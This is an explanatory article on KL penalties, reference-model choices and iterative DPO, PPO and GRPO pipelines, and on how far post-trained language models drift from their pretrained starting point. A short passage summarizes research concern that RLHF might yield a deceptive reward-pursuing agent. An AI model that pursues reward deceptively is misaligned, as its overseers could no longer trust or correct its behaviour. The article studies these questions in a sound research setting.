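# How far repeated post-training moves a language model from its pretrained starting point

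## What does a KL penalty promise about the pretrained model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, a series of shorter runs turns it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and works through math and coding problems. To try to keep the model near a known starting point, many of these runs include a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier model, the reference model. But post-training now takes many runs, and developers often change the reference model between them, so a penalty in every run does not determine how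 close the finished model is to the pretrained one.

### Pretraining and the stages after it

Take a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$. Pretraining adjusts the network to make

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible on average over the whole collection. Nothing in the formula separates good text from bad. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists what a network can pick up along with its skills when it imitates internet text: insults and threats, private addresses and passwords, plausible falsehoods. The outcome of this phase is the pretrained model, $\pi_0$, also known as the base model.

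A base model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush, then moves on to John McCain, an executive order about faith-based organizations, and the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

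$\pi_0$ is roughly a model of human writing, but web crawls now pick up text written by earlier language models, and developers also add machine-written text to pretraining data on purpose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats pretraining as learning to predict the output of a "camera", meaning the whole process that turns the world into training data, through the internet, scraping and filtering. If some of that data is machine-written, a good predictor will predict machine writing too. Staying close to $\pi_0$ therefore means staying close to a mixture of human and machine text in which human text predominates.

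Lambert divides post-training methods into three groups. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on chosen example responses and normally has no KL penalty. In preference optimization, a person or another model picks the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of preference optimization in which a separate reward model learns to score text from those comparisons and reinforcement learning then raises the score. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and returns a positive reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. The Tülu 3 recipe uses all three, with about a million SFT examples (mainly synthetic), about a million preference pairs and about ten thousand RLVR prompts.

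### KL divergence, its direction and its unit

For a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$, the quantity in the penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\bigl(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

The difference in the brackets is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for one response, and the sum averages it over responses from the model in training. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, although the log-ratio for a single response can be negative.

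The divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and training shifts this to 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.64 nats in the direction above and 1.61 nats in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's responses. If training then eliminates the rarer answer, the first figure rises only to 0.69, while the second becomes infinite. The usual penalty therefore penalizes a model lightly for no longer producing responses that the reference model produced, and heavily for often producing responses that the reference model rated as very unlikely.

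Pretraining and SFT use the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that supervised training minimizes the divergence from the data to the model, which punishes the model for giving low probability to anything in the data. Hubinger and colleagues use this difference to explain why pretrained models spread their probability widely, even over some text that no person would write, while models after RLHF often settle on a narrow range of responses (mode collapse). A model can therefore lose much of its variety even when the KL penalty is small.

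A KL figure depends on its unit, per token or per response, as well as its direction. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios, which is what the standard implementation that Lambert prints computes. A thousand-token response with an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats per response. The typical probability ratio between the two models is then 1.01 per token and about 22,000 per response. A ten-thousand-token chain of reasoning reaches the same 10 nats at 0.001 nats per token. Two published KL figures are hard to compare unless both come with the unit and the length of the responses.

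### What one stage of training aims at

KL-regularized training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over the training prompts. Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$, the KL coefficient, sets how much reward a given departure from the reference model must earn. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer.

This objective has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by whatever constant $Z(x)$ makes the total come to one:

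$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective, and the two terms that contain $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. This distribution is called an exponential tilt of the reference model.

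The tilt has a structure that makes precise what the penalty preserves. For any two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

At the optimum, two responses with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. A response the reference model could never produce stays impossible, however high its reward.

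The same coefficient $\beta$ can allow quite different distances from the reference model, depending on the reward and on what the reference model could already do. Suppose a correct answer to a prompt earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and the reference model is right 1% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the optimum is right 2.7% of the time and lies 0.01 nats from the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, it is right 99.6% of the time and lies 4.56 nats away. If the reference model is instead right half the time, the optimum with $\beta=0.1$ is almost always right and only 0.69 nats away.

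If rewards are bounded between 0 and $R$, a model that scores at least as well on $J$ as its reference can be at most $R/\beta$ nats from it on average, because beyond that distance the penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, this limit is 10 nats, more than twice the larger of the two distances. Learned reward models often have no such bound on their scores. The limit and the penalty also apply only to the training prompts, so the model may have moved further on other prompts.

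### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues noticed that the tilt has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalizes to give the posterior. In their account, the pretrained model $\pi_0$ is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the optimum of the training objective is the posterior.

The derivation assumes that rewards are never positive, so that $\exp(r)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. It then introduces a yes-or-no variable for whether a text $x$ is satisfactory, which is "yes" with probability $\exp(r(x))$. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, conditioning on "yes" gives the distribution of the pretrained model's texts given that they are inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, conditioning on "yes" gives exactly the tilt, and other values of $\beta$ only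 rescale the reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so any reward with an upper bound can be shifted to meet the assumption.

They also show that the KL-regularized objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of "yes" under the prior. Variational inference, a standard method for approximating a posterior, works by maximizing such a bound. The match may not be exact, because there may be no setting of the network's parameters that represents the posterior.

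They argue for this reading by pointing out that without the penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring text, every time. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would fix this, because even if one text really is the best, nobody wants a model that can write nothing else. They cite losses of fluency and diversity under reward maximization in translation, summarization, story generation and code. Methods that minimize a divergence to a target distribution without reinforcement learning get results comparable to those of the penalized method. They conclude that the divergence minimization, and hence the penalty, accounts for the method's success.

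Korbak and colleagues call their Bayesian account preliminary. It does not yet explain why earlier RLHF experiments found that average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and it is little help in choosing $\beta$. The algebra is sound, but it describes where training would end if a network of unlimited capacity converged fully. Real runs stop earlier, at a point that depends on the optimizer.

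### Fine-tuning as conditioning a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues want to use this result for safety. If a pretrained model is a predictor of text, a prompt conditions it to predict what would follow if those words had appeared in the world. They would like fine-tuning to also condition the model, in ways too indirect to write into a prompt. They call the idea that RLHF works this way the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If it holds, developers could reason about a fine-tuned model as they would about a predictor with a known condition. Hubinger and colleagues worry that RLHF instead produces an agent that pursues reward, perhaps deceptively, and that no choice of condition would safeguard against such an agent.

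They rate the hypothesis as plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. First, a pretrained network must contain mechanisms for predicting people who plan, and reward training might repurpose those mechanisms to choose the model's own outputs. Second, the right condition ("a helpful assistant of exactly this sort") might be so complex to encode that a simple goal, combined with working out what earns reward, is a simpler way to fit the training signal. They think KL regularization could help prevent the first failure by forcing the model to remain capable of general prediction.

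The exact correspondence would settle the question if it held in practice, but Hubinger and colleagues attach considerable caveats to it. They write that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping a run when the divergence reaches some threshold. They cite experiments by Gao and co-workers, in which a penalty increased the trained reward at a given KL distance but not the true reward that the trained one stood for. Hubinger and colleagues infer that the form of regularization may not matter much as long as there is some. But they doubt that the formal convergence result applies to early stopping or to the step-size control inside the optimizer. They also note that the experiments are only indirect evidence about their hypothesis, which concerns how a model generalizes rather than how much reward it gets. The penalized models did end up with a different balance of the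 two rewards, so they had learned something different.

Mode collapse is also a problem for the Bayesian reading. At the exact optimum, equally rewarded responses keep the relative odds they had in the pretrained model, so a model that settles on one high-scoring kind of response and abandons others just as good has not reached that optimum. Hubinger and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuned models may depart from the theory in other ways too. Even if the correspondence were perfect, it would not tell us which condition the training had imposed. A reward of 1 when a cat is in the picture corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for pictures that people find beautiful might amount to conditioning on beauty, on one rater's taste, or on an author who wants to please that rater. Hubinger and colleagues recommend at least using a bounded reward, because it limits the size of the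 update away from the pretrained distribution.

### Penalties, limits, early stopping and clipping

A KL penalty only trades distance against reward, so the final distance is a result of training. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, instead sets a hard limit. It maximizes expected reward while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new models below a fixed number $\delta$ in every situation, no matter how much reward a larger distance would bring. However, TRPO's second-order optimization scales badly to large networks.

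With early stopping, the developer tracks the divergence during training and ends the run when it reaches a threshold. This is close to a hard limit, but the divergence is estimated from sampled responses and checked only at certain points. It also doesn't determine what kind of model results, since the run ends with whatever model the optimizer had produced when the divergence reached the threshold.

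Clipping in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in much early RLHF work, does not limit how far a model can move from its pretrained starting point, though people sometimes think it does. For each sampled token, PPO divides the token's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the model that generated the current batch of data. Once an update pushes this ratio outside a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that improves the objective, clipping stops that token from contributing any further gradient. The model used for comparison changes with every batch, so the movement can accumulate.

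Clipping does not keep the ratio inside the range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all of its tasks, with an upper clipping limit of 1.2. This happens because samples share parameters. A clipped sample no longer contributes a gradient, but the gradients of other samples can push its ratio further out. In a count of over a million samples, the condition for this held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. The tasks were general reinforcement learning benchmarks, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

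Their theorem about KL does carry over to language models, because choosing a token is a choice among discrete options. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more options, the divergence from old to new can be infinite even if the sampled option's ratio stays within the clipping range. Clipping constrains only the sampled option, so an update can reduce another option's probability to zero, which makes that divergence infinite. The usual penalty measures the divergence from new to old, which can still be large. Suppose the old model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, just under 0.6, and one in a million, and an update moves all of the second token's probability to the third. If only the first token appeared in the batch, its ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, yet the divergence from new to old is about 8 nats at that token.

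Lambert notes that PPO and related algorithms often take only one gradient step per batch when training language models. The old and new policies are then still identical when the step begins, so clipping never acts and any restraint comes from the KL penalty. Tülu 3 used one update per batch for its 405B model and four for its 8B and 70B models, while DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, uses sixteen.

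### Whose distance the penalty measures

Korbak and colleagues write their objective with the pretrained model as the reference. Practice usually differs. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, the product of SFT, and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. The mathematics goes through unchanged for any reference model, but the promise attaches to whichever one the developer chose. With an SFT model as the reference, the optimum satisfies

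$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z.$$

The last two terms come from the stage with the KL penalty. The first comes from SFT, which normally has no such penalty, and the later stage's $\beta$ does not limit it. If another stage uses the resulting model as its reference, the first term will include all the change so far.

Suppose the pretrained model answers a prompt in the style of an assistant once in a thousand times, and SFT raises this to one in two. Counting only whether the answer has that style, the SFT model is 2.8 nats from the pretrained model. The next stage measures its KL penalty from the SFT model, so the penalty starts at zero. Returning to the pretrained model's rate of one in a thousand on that prompt would incur a penalty of about 0.69 nats.

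## How do iterative and online preference optimization work?

In iterative preference optimization, developers sample responses from the current model, collect comparisons between them, train on the comparisons, and repeat the process with the new model. Many developers also replace the reference model after each round, so the SFT model is the reference only in the first round. Most of these methods use the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss.

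### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single supervised loss targets the same optimum as RLHF. The derivation assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

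At the optimum of KL-regularized training, the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The $Z$ term is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the difference, which leaves only language-model probabilities. Putting the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the probability of the recorded preferences gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

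Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward of one response. Their difference, divided by $\beta$, is the margin $m$, which measures in nats how much more $\pi_\theta$ favors the preferred response than the reference model does. If training starts at the reference model, every margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. The gradient raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. With $\beta=0.1$, $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls from one half at zero margin to one tenth at 22 nats. So $\beta$ still controls how far the model moves, because it determines the margin at which a pair stops having much influence.

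No KL divergence appears in the loss, however. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair. A margin of 20 nats can mean that the preferred response gained 10 nats and the rejected one lost 10. It can also mean that the preferred response lost 5 and the rejected one lost 25, in which case the lost probability has gone to responses outside the dataset. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and saw the preferred responses lose probability. Adding an ordinary next-token loss on the preferred responses made them more likely instead. Accuracy after one round was 73.1% with the extra term and 61.8% without it.

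### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, people choose between them, and DPO trains on the finished dataset. The comparisons therefore cover the kinds of response that the reference model tends to write. Training changes what the model writes, and its new responses may have faults that none of the comparisons address. For example, a model that often skips its working on math problems may learn to write the steps out after one pass over the data. Its most common fault is then an error in the steps, but most of the pairs still contrast an answer with steps and an answer without, so further passes mainly widen the already large gap between the probabilities of those two kinds of answer.

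The mismatch can exist from the first update, because many developers reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. If the SFT model that generated a dataset's responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

Training longer on the old pairs seems to help little. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, found no significant gain after the first pass over their first dataset, while new rounds with new responses kept raising the score. Pang and colleagues compared two rounds with a single round on twice as many pairs, all from the first model. The single round reached 74.8% on GSM8K and the two rounds reached 78.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data, because the second round also had a new reference model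 and started from a better checkpoint.

### One round and the two choices after it

A round of iterative DPO goes as follows, with $\pi_t$ as the latest model.

1. For each prompt, $\pi_t$ writes several responses.
2. A reward model, an answer key, another language model or $\pi_t$ itself scores them. A high-scoring and a low-scoring response form a pair.
3. DPO trains on the new pairs, sometimes mixed with older ones, and produces $\pi_{t+1}$.
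4. The developer chooses the checkpoint from which the next round will start. This can be $\pi_{t+1}$ or an earlier model, such as the SFT model.
5. The developer chooses the next round's reference model, again $\pi_{t+1}$ or an earlier one.

The last two choices, the starting checkpoint and the reference model, are separate, although "continue from the latest model" can sound as if it covers both. The starting checkpoint only sets the initial parameters, while the reference model is the point from which the loss measures change. If round two starts from the round-one model but keeps the SFT model as its reference, the loss still counts the change made in round one. If the reference is reset to the round-one model, the loss no longer counts that change, just as it does not count the change made by SFT when the SFT model is the reference.

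Suppose that by the start of round two, a pair's preferred response has gained 20 nats on the rejected one since SFT, and $\beta=0.1$. If the reference is still the SFT model, the pair's weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ starts at 0.12, where $m$ is the gain relative to the reference. If the reference is reset to the current model, the weight starts at 0.5, so the same pair pushes the model about four times as hard in the direction it has already moved.

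Another design restarts from the SFT model in every round. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, introduced the name "Iterative DPO" for a two-round procedure of this kind. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human comparisons. The trained model then generated four responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The second round trained on the old and new pairs together. With their own loss, both rounds start from the SFT model, and they ran DPO in the same way. The second round raised DPO's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%. Because only data passes between rounds in this design, changes to the model's parameters do not accumulate. Xu and colleagues do not say which reference model the DPO runs used.

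Developers also choose how much data to keep from earlier rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a loop where each round trains on all comparisons collected so far, while Pang and colleagues use only pairs from the latest model.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that ordinary online sampling is passive. It relies on the model's own randomness, so a good response that the model almost never writes almost never gets a label. Newer algorithms therefore steer sampling toward responses whose quality is uncertain.

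### Rounds that start from the latest model

In Pang and colleagues' method, round $t$ starts from model $M_t$ and also uses $M_t$ as the reference model in the DPO term. The first reference was a chat model, not the pretrained model. In each round, the model writes 30 solutions to each problem, and the answer key determines which have the right final answer. Up to ten pairs per problem then match a right solution with a wrong one. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds.

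Liu and colleagues make the same two choices and take their labels from a reward model, except in round one, which uses existing ranked responses. Their concern is length. Without a correction, responses by round three were about three times as long as GPT-4's. Their fix adds a term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\bigr),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. With their $\alpha$ of 0.02, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer than its rival contributes 2 inside $\sigma$. At $\beta=0.1$ the loss then treats the pair as if it already had a margin of 20 nats, so it has little further influence. They leave this term out in round one, because their starting model's responses were shorter than those of the leading models. They also search for the best $\beta$ again in each round, between 0.01 and 0.1, so the strength of the penalty can vary tenfold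 within one run.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, do without an external judge. Their method, DICE, begins with a model that has been through DPO once and scores each response by

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)},$$

the implicit reward from the round before, minus a length penalty. The best and worst responses form the pair, and $\pi_{t-1}$ is both the starting checkpoint and the reference model for the new round. Apart from the length penalty, a response scores highly if the previous round made it more likely. The new labels therefore tend to push the model further along the path it has just taken. Chen and colleagues recognize that this reward is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences and that relying on it alone could make the model forget what it knew. They mix in some of the original preference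 pairs, which gives each round a link to the original data even though the reference model keeps moving.

A model can also grade its own responses in words. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on examples of following instructions and of judging responses. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response out of five three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO. Over two DPO rounds, the model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, so the labels improved along with the responses. Average response length also grew, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Each round starts from the previous round's model, but the description of the method does not specify the reference model, so we can't infer from the starting checkpoint that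 the reference was reset too.

Several groups have since changed what the self-grading model judges. Meta-Rewarding, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, also has the model grade its own grades, and trains it to judge as well as to write. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judges single reasoning steps. Each preference pair is a better and a worse next step after the same beginning, so the log-ratios cover one step rather than a whole response.

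*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, explicitly resets the reference to the current model each round. It defines the reward for a response as its log-probability under that same model, so each round increases the odds of more likely responses over less likely ones. At the exact optimum with $\beta=1$, odds of 2 to 1 between two responses become 4 to 1 after one round and 16 to 1 after two.

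Not all methods reset the reference model each round. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes several rounds of online DPO in which the latest model generates new pairs, but the loss uses a "fixed reference model" with no round index. This could mean that the reference is fixed only within each round. Short descriptions of iterative DPO are often ambiguous on this point.

### Moving the reference without new responses

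Iterative methods usually update the training data and the reference model together, but they can update either one alone. Stepwise DPO, introduced in *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), splits an existing preference dataset into chunks and trains on them one after another. The model from each step becomes the starting checkpoint and reference model for the next, but it never generates responses for training.

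Kim and colleagues argue that the reference model acts as a lower bound. The loss falls as the trained model favors preferred responses by more than the reference model does, so if the reference model already favors them, the trained model must favor them more strongly to reach the same loss. Before any training on their second chunk, they found that the average of $\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$ on it was −38.6 for the SFT model and −25.1 for the model after step one. The term "lower bound" is loose, since nothing guarantees that the trained model will favor the preferred response by more than the reference model does on every pair.

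Kim and colleagues also tried starting step two from the SFT model while using the newer model as the reference, which shows that the starting model and the reference can be chosen separately. The initial loss was much higher because the SFT model's average margin starts 13.5 nats below the new reference's. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair with a margin of -13.5 nats has a loss of 1.58, compared with 0.69 when training starts from the reference itself. They chose to start from the latest model because training was more stable.

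Averaged over four benchmarks, sDPO scored 74.31, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. When the data was split randomly instead of ordered from easy to hard, sDPO scored 72.56, about the same as ordinary DPO. The gain therefore seems to depend on training on the easier data first, since resetting the reference model alone gave no improvement in this test.

It is less clear whether the reference model should already have been trained on the same pairs. After training on the second chunk, the model's average on that chunk jumped to 84.35. Kim and colleagues read this as overfitting and warn against using such a model as the reference for the same data. *Pre-DPO* (2025) deliberately uses a reference model that has already been through preference training. In a test with two halves of a dataset, a reference model worked better on the half it had been trained on than on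 the other. Kim and colleagues inferred the danger from the size of the average and did not train with that reference. The *Pre-DPO* result is therefore more direct evidence, although it comes from a different setup.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference model during a single run on a fixed dataset. Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), comes with two update rules. The soft rule averages the parameters of the two models after every training step:

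$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The hard rule copies the current model every $\tau$ steps and leaves the reference model alone in between:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\theta\qquad\text{every }\tau\text{ steps}.$$

No gradient flows through either update. With $\alpha=0$, the soft rule is ordinary DPO. For larger values, the original reference model's share of the average is $(1-\alpha)^n$ after $n$ updates. At $\alpha=0.6$, a value used in the experiments, that share is 1% after five training steps. If the model's parameters moved by the same amount at every step, the updated reference model would trail the model by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps, which is two thirds of a step at $\alpha=0.6$ and nine steps at $\alpha=0.1$. Under the hard rule, the distance between the model and its reference builds up between updates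 and returns to zero at each one. The tested intervals ranged from 32 to 1,024 steps.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report better results with both rules than with a fixed reference. Despite the name, neither rule caps the KL divergence as TRPO does. The DPO loss only discourages the model from moving away from the reference, and both rules move that reference along with the model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for TRL, a software library for post-training, that applies the weighted average only every $T_{\mathrm{sync}}$ steps. With $\alpha=0.6$ and an update every 512 steps, the original reference model keeps a 40% share after 512 steps and 16% after 1,024. Readers therefore need both $\alpha$ and the update interval to tell how quickly the reference model moves.

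### Online labeling, batch by batch

Even in iterative DPO, the data become outdated within a round as the model changes. Pang and colleagues allow up to 5,000 training steps on pairs from one checkpoint. Fully online methods reduce this to a single step. In Online AI Feedback (OAIF), described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model writes two responses at each training step, another language model picks the better one, and the loss updates the current model immediately. A model does the labeling because people would be too slow and too expensive.

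In online preference optimization, the model that generates the responses can change at every step while the reference model stays fixed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) by default uses the seed model, the one from which training began, as the reference in its DPO objective, so the loss still compares the current model with the seed model.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that OAIF narrows the gap between data and model but uses losses that were designed for fixed datasets and never properly adapted to online training. It proposes an algorithm that learns from online AI rewards instead of pairwise labels.

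The table lists the reference model only where the description of a method specifies it.

| Method | Source of labels | Starting checkpoint | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | People, or an existing dataset | SFT model | SFT model, fixed |
| Iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues | People, then a reward model | SFT model in both rounds | Not specified |
| Self-rewarding training, Yuan and colleagues | The latest model | Latest model | Not specified |
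| Iterative reasoning preference optimization, Pang and colleagues | Answer key | Latest model | Latest model |
| Iterative length-regularized DPO, Liu and colleagues | Existing rankings, then a reward model | Latest model | Latest model |
| DICE, Chen and colleagues | Log-ratio of the last two models, plus original pairs | Latest model | Latest model |
| sDPO, Kim and colleagues | Existing dataset, in chunks | Latest model | Latest model |
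| TR-DPO, soft rule, Gorbatovski and colleagues | Existing dataset | SFT model, single run | Weighted average, updated every step |
| TR-DPO, hard rule, Gorbatovski and colleagues | Existing dataset | SFT model, single run | Current model, copied every $\tau$ steps |
| OAIF | Another language model, at every step | Single continuous run | Separate choice; online labeling works with a fixed or moving one |
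| Online DPO in rounds, *LegalDrill* | Environment or a stronger model | Latest model | Fixed, as the loss is written |

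## Which reference models do published training pipelines use?

Most published pipelines that identify their reference model compute the KL penalty against a model that has already had some fine-tuning. The exception among those described here is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but it used the pretrained model as the reference for only the first 400 of 10,400 steps. Most pipelines also include stages with no KL penalty, and some developers have dropped the penalty from reinforcement learning too.

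### Early pipelines and the SFT reference

OpenAI's InstructGPT used its SFT model as the reference for reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs (passes over the data) on responses written by its labelers. The model began to overfit after one epoch, judging by its loss on held-out examples, but OpenAI kept training because more epochs improved both reward model scores and human ratings. PPO then started from the SFT model, with a KL penalty for moving away from it, so the penalty did not include any movement away from GPT-3 during those 16 epochs.

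The main InstructGPT models also had a link to the pretraining data. Their objective was

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}[\log\pi(x)].$$

The last term is ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, with weight $\gamma$. OpenAI added it because PPO had made the model worse on public language benchmarks. It partly protects against forgetting, but it does not directly limit how far the model's answers to users can move.

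*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a similar objective without access to the pretraining data, so it puts SFT examples in the last term. Both terms pull the model toward the result of SFT. The paper names the SFT model as the reference "in the first iteration of RLHF", which suggests that later iterations used a newer one.

Anthropic trained its early assistant with a very weak penalty for diverging from the initial policy. For the 52-billion-parameter model, that policy was a context-distilled model, meaning one trained to behave without a prompt as it had behaved with one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and a divergence typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically lowered the reward by at most about 0.1 points. On Anthropic's scale, a 0.1-point difference means that people should prefer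 the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. Anthropic's researchers thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Anthropic also repeated the process. Crowdworkers compared responses from the best policies so far, and the researchers added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new preference models, then new policies. They say they trained a new model in each iteration instead of continuing with the same one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the starting point as the SFT model every time. As in Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO, only data passed from round to round.

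Wolf and colleagues compare this design with two others. One continues from the latest policy. The other starts from a point on the line between the previous round's initial and final parameters, and measures the KL penalty from that point.

Meta's Llama 2 chat models depended more on rejection sampling. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and fine-tuning continues on the highest-scoring ones, much as in SFT. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only this method until the fourth RLHF version. After that, it ran PPO on the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated these samples, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta averaged models from runs with different data or settings at each reward-model, SFT or DPO stage.

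### DeepSeek-R1 and its 400-step reset

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed recipe for two models, R1-Zero and R1, both trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). During training, the model writes a group of 16 answers to each question. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't need the separate value network that PPO uses. It clips updates as PPO does and includes the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

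DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It used programs to reward correct answers and the right format. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

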